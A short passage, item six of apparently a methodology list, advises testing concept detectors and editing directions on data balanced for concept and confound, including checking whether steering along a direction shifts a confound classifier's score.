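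6. **Test on balanced data.** For a detector, report the accuracy in all four combinations of concept and confound. For an editing direction, take a step along it and check whether a classifier for the confound, trained on balanced data, changes its score. If directions overlap, some change is legitimate, so compare it with the change when the concept alone is added to the input.
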